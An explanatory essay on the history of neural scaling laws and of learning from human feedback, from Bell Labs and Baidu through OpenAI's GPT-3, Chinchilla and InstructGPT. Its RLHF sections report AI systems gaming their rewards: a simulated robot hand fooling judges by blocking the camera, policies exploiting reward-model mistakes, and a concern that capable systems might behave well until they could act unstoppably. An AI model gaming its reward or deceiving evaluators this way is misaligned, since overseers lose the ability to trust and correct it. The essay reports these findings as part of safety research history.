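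To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run than Gopher. The best use of GPT-3's compute, by the same rule, would have been a model of roughly 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

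Developers now train models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the rule as about 20 tokens per parameter and stresses that this is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many customers also pays to run its model every day, so it may prefer to spend more on training a small model with extra text, because that model is cheaper to run. The 2020 recipe is therefore obsolete, but developers still use its method of fitting curves to small runs to plan large ones.

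### What the work was for

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", according to the paper's contribution note. Tom Brown, Alec Radford and two colleagues developed the efficient version of the transformer that the team used. Four of the ten authors later co-founded Anthropic, and the acknowledgements include two more of its future co-founders, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. People who worried about AI clearly took an interest in the results, since the acknowledgements also include Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

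But the paper gives no safety motive and, like the GPT-3 paper, reads as capabilities research, or perhaps as physics. In the introduction, Kaplan and colleagues justified studying language by saying that most reasoning tasks can be expressed in it and that text is abundant. At the end, they proposed testing the scaling laws on images and video, looking for a theory that explains the laws, and finding better ways to split large models across many chips.

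The closest thing to evidence of a safety motive from the time is a May 2020 interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Hernandez, whom Kaplan and colleagues also thanked, measured AI progress on OpenAI's Foresight team, which his interviewer, Arden Koehler, introduced as "one of the safety teams". He said that people arguing about AI often talked past each other, because some meant what it could already do and others meant what it might do later. He wanted to ground the conversation in measurements, which he hoped would help policymakers, researchers and people deciding whether to work on AI. He said this before any of the scaling-laws authors had a company of their own to defend.

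However, Hernandez was not one of the authors, and he was describing his team's work in general. He said the work should inform people in industry, among others. He also gave a reason for it unrelated to safety, which was that most of the team were former physicists and "physicists just want to understand things".

Researchers in the same circle had been making similar measurements for some time. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, which showed how fast the largest training runs were growing, and McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei published a study of how training speeds up when a model reads more text at each step. This earlier work makes it more believable that forecasting was a real aim in 2020, although a company that wanted to build larger models would have needed the same studies.

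The clearest statement of a safety purpose came much later, in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders. One said the scaling work had been part of the safety team Amodei started at OpenAI, "because we thought that forecasting AI trends was important" for getting people to take safety seriously. Another repeated the reason Amodei had given for GPT-2, that RLHF required a better model.

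Of these two aims, only forecasting gives a reason to publish scaling laws, since researchers who need a better model for RLHF can use them in private. The forecasting aim also fits what the co-founders said about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of them recalled talking to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for that paper, and called it "almost a kind of political project" to make the subject respectable. The co-founders could well have hoped that a graph would persuade people who had not been convinced by arguments.

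Still, the co-founders were looking back on a paper that had helped make them rich, and other remarks give a different impression. In the 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, scaling laws are listed with GPT-3 as work the team was known for, before the safety research it had "also" done. When a colleague in *Building Anthropic* asked Kaplan why he worked on AI, he joked that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

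Forecasting probably did motivate at least some of the authors, given what Hernandez said at the time. But no known document from 2020 or earlier gives forecasting as the reason for this paper, and curiosity and OpenAI's need to plan GPT-3 would have been reason enough to write it.

### Should they have published it?

Critics say the paper showed competitors where to invest. Before it was published, executives who paid for a model ten times larger were gambling that size would help. Afterwards, they could use the paper to estimate the improvement and decide how to divide the budget. The critics argue that if the authors wanted more time for safety work, they had no reason to give this information to companies that might use it to go faster.

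There is good evidence that competitors paid attention to the scaling findings. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the field had been training ever larger models as a result of the 2020 work. They listed three that followed GPT-3, with 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters. None was trained on more than about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3. But their developers could also imitate GPT-3, a working model and so more persuasive than a graph. The scaling paper and GPT-3 appeared only four months apart, so it is hard to say how much the paper added.

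Because the advice was wrong, these developers also wasted some of their compute. For about two years they built models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them and cost more to run than necessary. The paper may therefore have increased investment in AI while making each dollar less effective, though nobody intended this and the waste ended when DeepMind published its correction.

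Defenders reply that everyone, including governments and safety researchers, needs forecasts to prepare. Hernandez's example was Moore's Law. Someone in the 1960s who knew that chips would keep improving for decades could have foreseen the internet and smartphones, and planned for them. He also thought that most people find a continuing curve easier to accept than the judgement of expert forecasters. Anthropic later based its own case for existing on a forecast. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it conceded that its expectations might sound grandiose, but said there was enough evidence of rapid progress to justify preparing for AI that transforms the world.

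This defence would be stronger if the formulas predicted something outsiders could use. An engineer can use the paper to plan a training run, but a minister who learns that the loss will fall from 2.3 to 1.6 doesn't know whether to worry about jobs, fraud or weapons. Even skilled forecasters underestimated progress. In 2021, when the scaling laws had been public for more than a year, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published predictions by 73 forecasters about the exam questions on which DeepMind later tested Chinchilla. On average they expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that 15 months early. This is only one test, and the forecasters may have ignored the scaling laws, but it suggests that the paper did much less to prepare outsiders than to help people who were already building models.

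OpenAI could have published less. A graph of loss against compute would have shown that progress was steady and likely to continue, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The rules for choosing the model's size and the amount of text it processes at each step were useful mainly to builders, and OpenAI could have kept them private. Other researchers could not then have checked the work, and sceptics would have had an excuse to ignore it. But outside checking also had a drawback. When DeepMind found the mistake, it showed every other laboratory how to get a better model for the same money.

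## Who discovered scaling, and would others have pursued it anyway?

Keeping the scaling laws private would have gained little time if other companies already knew about them or would soon have found them. By 2020 many researchers had noticed that neural networks make fewer errors when they are larger and learn from more data. A few had measured the pattern well enough to predict results, but hardly anyone had spent millions of dollars because of it. OpenAI's researchers were not the first to notice or measure the pattern, so the case that they sped up AI depends mostly on their spending.

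### Learning curves at Bell Labs

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs, an American telephone company's research laboratory, were working on neural networks that read handwriting. Testing a single change to LeNet, one of the best networks of the day, on 60,000 examples could take three weeks of computer time. Researchers therefore compared designs on a small sample and kept the winner, but the best design on a little data was not always the best on a lot. Cortes and colleagues instead trained each design on several small samples and fitted a curve to its errors:

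$$E(m) = a + \frac{b}{m^{\alpha}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $E$ is the error on new examples, and $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They could extend the curve to guess how a design would do on the full set, and drop poor designs early.

This is the same kind of formula that OpenAI published 27 years later. However, Cortes and colleagues wanted to save computer time and assumed that their networks were already large enough, so their result gave no reason to build bigger ones.

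### Baidu's measurements

According to 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's fiercest former employee", 2026), a Chinese business article, Dario Amodei got his job at Baidu because an engineer, Gregory Diamos, saw code he had written at Stanford. Most speech-recognition researchers were then refining their algorithms, but Amodei, who was new to the field, looked at scale instead. At the end of 2015, he and his colleagues reported that their system, Deep Speech 2, made about 40% fewer word errors with each tenfold increase in the recorded speech used to train it.

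The approach was not an obvious winner, even inside Baidu. The journalist 成 (2026) reports in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* that a team of engineers in Beijing narrowly beat the Silicon Valley group in an internal speech-recognition test. Baidu still put Andrew Ng, who led the Silicon Valley group, in charge of the Beijing speech team too.

After Amodei left, Diamos and eight others at Baidu tested whether the pattern held beyond speech (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*). They divided each dataset into samples, each about twice as large as the one before, with the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each sample, they searched for the size of model that made the fewest errors on separate test examples. The project took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many chips.

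In every area they tried, error fell as a power law of the amount of data, but the exponents varied widely, as the table shows. For the two language tasks, "error" means the model's loss.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
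| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |

Theorists in the early 1990s had derived exponents of a half or more, but the measured exponents were smaller, so real systems learned more slowly than the theory predicted. Hestness and colleagues also found that a better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. For example, two very different kinds of language model had nearly identical exponents.

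An executive who read these results in 2018 could reasonably have spent the company's money on speech or images. Language had the smallest exponents, and Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need much more data to improve significantly. The discovery that one model could learn many tasks from text made language attractive, and Baidu had not tested whether a model could do this.

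The Baidu team came closer than OpenAI to the right balance between model size and data. They found that the best size for a word-prediction model grew as about the 0.7 power of the amount of text, so a model ten times larger would need roughly 28 times as much text. OpenAI's 2020 rule implies a little over twice as much, and DeepMind's later correction implies ten times as much. The comparison is rough, because Baidu looked for the best model for a given amount of text, while the other two teams looked for the best use of a given amount of compute. But a company that took the Baidu paper seriously would have been less likely to build models that were too big for their data.

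The paper was public. Three months later, Colyer (2018) wrote in a review, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, that its implications "could even impact company strategies". Baidu Research openly hoped the findings would start a conversation about how to "speed up deep learning progress". Even if the safety researchers at OpenAI had kept quiet about scaling, anyone who read the Baidu paper would have known the basic idea.

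In 2019, about four months before OpenAI published its paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues went further in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They combined model size and data in a single formula, fitted it to small models and used it to predict the errors of larger ones. DeepMind later used the same kind of formula to correct OpenAI's advice.

### Did Baidu come first?

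In November 2024, Amodei said on a podcast that he had seen speech models improve with scale at Baidu ten years earlier, and people began to argue about who deserved credit for discovering scaling. *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a press report reposted by Sensi Tech Hub, contrasts the debate with the usual view that America leads in large models.

Treating this as a contest between countries is odd, since Baidu's laboratory was in California and Amodei worked for both Baidu and OpenAI. In *Focus on the Future Learn from the Past*, Ng described his Baidu team's result as "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws". That seems fair, since Baidu was the first to show the pattern across several fields. OpenAI then measured it for transformers over a much wider range, and added the relation between loss and compute that a company needs to plan a large training run.

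### "The Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei took the idea to OpenAI and set it out in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The journalist Kevin Roose published the first ten of its more than 25 pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei thought that most AI researchers were being too clever. People make a snowflake, he wrote, by filling a chamber with water vapour, setting the temperature and pressure, and waiting, not by assembling bits of ice by hand. In the same way, researchers should give a large and fairly simple network enough compute and experience, and let intelligent behaviour form.

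He described the hypothesis again to Patel in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As he remembered it, the document named seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal the system can keep getting better at, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. Everything else, including most new methods, mattered much less.

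The document was also about safety. Roose reports that Amodei disagreed with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, who favoured elaborate safeguards. He thought it better to get the general conditions right and let a model learn what was safe. Most of the unpublished pages are similar arguments with safety researchers. The document is better evidence than his later interviews that he was already thinking about scaling and safety together before GPT-2.

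The document's date is slightly uncertain. Roose and Amodei both give 2017, but Amodei also told Patel that GPT-1 had just come out at the time, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. Either way, the document came before "The Bitter Lesson", a March 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that throughout the history of AI, general methods that use more computing power have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

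Anyone could read Sutton's essay, but a company could not have learned from it what to build. Sutton is sceptical of large language models, as Patel pointed out to Amodei. Amodei's document was not specifically about language models either, and he had doubts of his own. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the trend would continue all the way to extremely capable AI.

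Several early employees told Roose that the document had changed their minds about scale. Roose thinks it may have started the AI race by leading OpenAI to test the hypothesis on language models. Alec Radford's success with GPT-1 was surely another cause. Roose was also promoting a book due out the next day, so he had a reason to make his discovery sound important. OpenAI never published the document, so it could influence rivals only through people who had worked there.

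### Multiple discovery, credit and blame

Sociologists call it multiple discovery when several people independently make the same finding at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention requires existing knowledge and tools as well as an able inventor, and that once a society has the knowledge and tools, one of its many able people is likely to make the invention.

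Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, went further and argued that this is the normal way for science to advance, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others gave up when they saw the published result. He still thought great scientists mattered. Lord Kelvin found that others had independently made at least 32 of his discoveries, but it took many people to make them all.

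The measurement of scaling fits this theory fairly well. By 2017 several laboratories had the large datasets, fast chips and flexible neural networks needed to see the pattern. The teams were not entirely independent, since Diamos had brought Amodei to Baidu and the OpenAI team knew the Baidu paper. But Rosenfeld and colleagues were at a university, with no obvious connection to either company, and reached similar conclusions within months of OpenAI.

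If someone else would have made a discovery anyway, the first discoverer's counterfactual effect is only how much sooner it came. OpenAI's effect was close to nothing for the basic finding that error falls predictably with scale, because Baidu had already published it. It was perhaps a year or two for the formulas relating loss to compute. The same reasoning limits the credit OpenAI can claim. If scaling laws helped people forecast AI and prepare for it, those people would have had most of that benefit without OpenAI.

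Merton's point about Kelvin makes it harder to excuse Amodei in this way. He worked on Deep Speech 2, wrote the internal document, guided the scaling-laws research and led GPT-3. Someone else could have done any one of these, but replacing him in all four would have been much harder.

The theory also doesn't predict well whether anyone will fund an idea. A second scientist can repeat a discovery with a few ideas and modest equipment, but a giant training run needs an executive who will pay for it. Ogburn and Thomas listed discoveries that people had made more than once, so their list can't show how often everyone understands an idea but nobody pays to carry it out.

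### Who else would pay for it?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern was among the first to argue that GPT-3 had changed the field. In *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern recalled that OpenAI released the model in May 2020 to "remarkably little interest from researchers". Karen Hao describes similarly little interest among the companies that could have afforded to copy it.

According to Hao, Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022. Researchers at Meta asked for the resources to build large language models, but their leaders were not interested, so the researchers had to scrape together chips themselves. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did not believe that scaling alone would lead to real scientific advances. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated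 large models as one more research topic. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received a billion dollars to build something without clearly explaining what it was for.

Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, helped spread the idea at DeepMind after moving there in October 2019. Hao reports that Irving soon circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for scaling up language models and suggested that language alone might be enough to produce general intelligence. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into this work.

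However, the rivals did more before ChatGPT than Hao's account suggests. The table lists some of the largest models that other organisations made public between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A sparse model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each word, so its size isn't comparable with the sizes of the other models.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion (sparse) |
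| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion (sparse) |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
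| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |

In May 2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that rivals had "done their own GPT-3s". Some had gone well beyond GPT-3. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations (at six per parameter per token), eight times as many as GPT-3. Google was therefore already willing to do large training runs seven months before ChatGPT came out.

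Hao is right about a later and more expensive stage. Before ChatGPT, these companies paid for large models out of research budgets and mostly kept them from the public. Afterwards they reorganised around the technology. Fortune (2023) described a wave of aggressive investment across China after ChatGPT, led by Baidu. Baidu had published its measurements almost five years before ChatGPT, but a popular product clearly did more than those measurements to persuade it to spend on this scale.

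### How much sooner did it happen?

The models in the table show that other organisations could build something like GPT-3, but not that any would have done so without its example, because nearly all the models' developers had seen GPT-3 first. A capable rival could follow quickly. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher in November and December 2020, only six months after the GPT-3 paper, though it didn't publish the model until December 2021. But by the time it trained Gopher, DeepMind had read both the paper and Irving's memo, so the model is weak evidence that DeepMind would have scaled up independently.

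GShard, a translation system, is more useful evidence. Google published it a month after GPT-3 and must have started the work earlier, so at least one rival was already willing to try very large models for its own reasons. But GShard is a sparse model, which takes much less compute to train than an ordinary one of the same size, and Google built it for a single task.

The growth of ordinary models before GPT-3 also suggests a short delay. Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model came a year after GPT-2 and was about eleven times larger. If other companies had kept growing their models at that rate, one of them would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. But growth would probably have been slower, because each step costs about ten times as much as the one before, and at some point a research manager has to ask the chief executive for the money.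 OpenAI was also partly responsible for the earlier growth, since Nvidia had presented its 8-billion-parameter model as a larger GPT-2.

Critics of the safety researchers give longer estimates. One guess is that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. They argue that no other company had both such strong faith in scaling and the money to act on it, and that Microsoft might not have invested in OpenAI without GPT-2. In online discussions after GPT-3, some people who thought large models were inevitable estimated that OpenAI was at most a few years ahead of less committed rivals.

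These two guesses are closer than such strong disagreement would suggest. The dispute is partly about whether a few years matter. One participant in those discussions thought a gap of about two years would make little difference to alignment research, and that it was better for OpenAI to get there first than for someone worse to get there later. A critic who thinks safety researchers urgently need time would consider two years a serious loss.

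The answer also depends on whether one imagines history without OpenAI or only without its safety researchers' participation. Without OpenAI, Nvidia would have had no GPT-2 to enlarge, and scaling could plausibly have been delayed by several years. If just the safety researchers had refused to take part, Radford and Ilya Sutskever would still have been there, and Sutskever already wanted to test how far transformers could go. OpenAI would have lost the leader of GPT-3 and several of its best engineers, but it would still have had Microsoft's money if GPT-2 had been good enough to win it.

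In the second case, it seems most likely that a model of GPT-3's size would have arrived one to two years later. The date would have depended on the keenest rival, so what Microsoft, Nvidia and parts of Google were already doing matters more than the reluctance Hao found at Meta. Still, a rival could be slow. Meta's researchers took two years to match GPT-3, even though OpenAI had already shown that the method worked and published much of it.

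## How did learning from human feedback become part of commercial chatbots?

Unlike GPT-3 and the scaling laws, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began explicitly as safety research. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote four main papers that took it from simulated robots to a commercial language model. In each paper, they gave AI safety as a reason for the work. They also wanted a method that companies would be glad to use, and they had developed one by 2022.

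### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for most other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A formula that defines a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensors will probably leave something out, and the robot may then earn its reward without making a decent egg. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had described this problem a year earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

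A person can also teach by demonstration, but only if they can do the task. Nobody can easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. People can still tell whether the robot is moving well, and Christiano wanted a way for AI systems to learn from that judgement alone.

He had been writing about the idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by their likely consequences, and then to train the system towards the highly rated ones. He also expected the basic version to run into trouble, because the consequences of a very capable system's actions might be too hard to judge, or the system might behave well until it could do serious harm and then act too quickly for anyone to stop it. After leaving OpenAI, he told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that if machines did nearly all the important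 thinking and were misaligned, it would be as though there were ten bad employees for every human being.

Christiano worked on the basic version because stronger methods, such as debate and amplification, depended on it. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, also depends on it. In that method, people train AI assistants with human feedback and then use them to evaluate harder tasks. All three methods require a system to learn from slow, expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical, because a program might need thousands of hours of practice and nobody could watch it all. He hoped that a working example would interest more people in the harder problems.

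When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using a computer program to imitate the human judge. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that an experiment with real people would be more convincing.

### How the method works

RLHF saves human time by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. The reward model then scores the program's attempts in place of people. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two attempts rather than score each one, because they found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores.

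Suppose a person compares attempts A and B, and the reward model gives them scores of $r_A$ and $r_B$. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns the scores into a predicted probability that the person will choose A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model's predicted chance that people will choose A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1.0 more than B, the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.0 gives 88%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

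Before training, the scores are meaningless. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people made, by reducing the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the predicted chance of A from 73% to 71%.

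Researchers use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a program, called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. As the policy improves, people compare its newer attempts, and the researchers update the reward model.

Language models need one more ingredient. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people have already compared, and a policy can find strange text that scores well for no good reason. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore used a penalty, borrowed from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, for straying from the starting model:

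$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\rho$ gives the response's probability under the starting model, and $\pi$ gives its probability under the policy. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times more likely, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$, so the change is worthwhile only if the response scores well enough to outweigh the penalty.

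Ziegler and colleagues also tried leaving the penalty out when training a model to continue passages of fiction cheerfully. Another program scored the cheerfulness, and the model began to write things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The best compromise between score and penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Ideal training would multiply the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. The starting model still matters a great deal, because a response it would almost never produce needs a very high score to become common.

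### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. For the standard tasks, they hid the true score from the program and used it only to measure success. The human judges, mostly contractors, read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips lasting a second or two. They usually needed three to five seconds to choose.

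| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, clearly worse on others |
| Robot doing backflips | 900 | Landed upright and repeated the flip |
| Robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of scenery confused it |

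Programs sometimes learned better from human feedback than from a game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, a program that plays at random rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom scores and has little to learn from. The human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program trained on their choices beat one trained on the true score. In Q*bert, however, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

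The backflip shows the method's appeal most clearly. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing their own formula for a backflip, but it produced a less elegant flip than the one learned from comparisons. The Atari experiments also made human feedback look affordable. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of human time, worth $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

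These results are weaker than they look in some respects. Each result with real people on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledged that the basic idea was not new, since others had learned rewards from people's comparisons years earlier, on simpler tasks. But the experiments were enough to show that human feedback could train modern neural networks with a reasonable amount of human effort, which was the researchers' aim.

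OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the project as safety research. OpenAI described it as typical of its safety team's work. DeepMind (2017), whose safety team took part, warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could be dangerous.

They also reported a failure that would matter more for later systems. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object, and this fooled the judges into rewarding it. The researchers fixed the problem for that robot by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people see depth.

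In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. Its behaviour had changed since people judged it, so the comparisons no longer covered what it was doing.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with human demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting system outperformed a program that only imitated people. The researchers again found cases in which the policy exploited mistakes in the reward model. Geoffrey Irving and Amodei worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Leike at DeepMind.

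### The first attempts with language

Christiano had hoped to apply the method to language by the middle of 2018 and to build a first version of amplification by the end of that year. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him try the method on an older type of language model, but the results were not promising enough to continue. Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and then move on to debate, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on language. The team published its first results in September 2019.

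Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the easier tasks, the model continued extracts from novels, either cheerfully or with vivid description, and contractors chose the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its writing to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

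Summaries were harder. The team collected 60,000 choices for summaries of Reddit posts and another 60,000 for summaries of news articles. The contractors preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model was mostly copying, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article.

Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model themselves, 29 from the trained model were accurate, against 6 from the original. However, they suspected that the contractors were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy and not thinking much about the summaries' other qualities. A trivial program that copied an article's first three sentences beat the trained model 60% to 40%. The reward model had learned what the contractors rewarded, which differed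 from what the researchers wanted.

In one of the team's training runs, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the text people would rate worst while still writing fluent English. The contractors had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

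Ziegler and colleagues said the work was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". For safety, they saw it as a step towards debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, which all require people and machines to communicate in language. For capabilities, they thought it could correct mistakes that training on human examples alone would leave, especially in dialogue. So they were aware of the commercial possibilities three years before ChatGPT.

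### Better summaries

When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. A year after the first paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models in the style of GPT-3. Benjamin Mann and Tom Brown helped train them.

This time the researchers managed the contractors more closely, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking their choices throughout. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team collected nearly 65,000 comparisons.

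People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those of the original Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users, 43% of the time. They chose those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback about 65% of the time, even after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for its tendency to write longer summaries. That model also summarised news articles well without having trained on any.

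The comparison between the two kinds of training was not quite fair. The imitating model learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, while the other model also learned from thousands of hours of careful paid work. Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better data rather than from reinforcement learning.

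In another experiment, the researchers relaxed the penalty by different amounts and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. A little training against the reward model improved them. With more training, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores predicted worse summaries. This happened because the reward model was an imperfect copy of people's preferences, and a policy trained heavily to maximize its scores also learned its mistakes.

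Stiennon and colleagues said long-term safety was one of their main motives. They wrote that a false summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems would make subtler and more serious mistakes. They also warned that people could use the method to train models that manipulate others or make them dependent on the technology.

### InstructGPT

By then, Christiano thought the method was almost ready for products. Several members of his team began applying it to the models OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe came to lead that work, which became a separate team. Other safety projects have since turned into product teams too. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on the theory of alignment, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over his team.

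*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of models built from GPT-3. Lowe and Leike led the work, and Christiano and John Schulman were among the other authors. The researchers started from the premise that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. Asked to explain something, GPT-3 might respond with a list of similar requests, because that is a plausible continuation of the text.

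Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs to compare, so the researchers got many comparisons from each ranking. They used these to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
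3. The model practised on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring its responses and a penalty for straying from the model trained in the first step.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking.

The contractors who helped train InstructGPT preferred the responses of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. They chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what was wanted. Contractors who had not helped train the models had similar preferences.

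The 1.3-billion-parameter model was better at doing what one company's customers typically asked for, most often a piece of writing or a list of ideas. This does not mean that it knew more or reasoned better than the larger model, and on a test of truthfulness it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. But for someone choosing a product, following instructions may matter more than abilities that GPT-3 had but rarely used when prompted.

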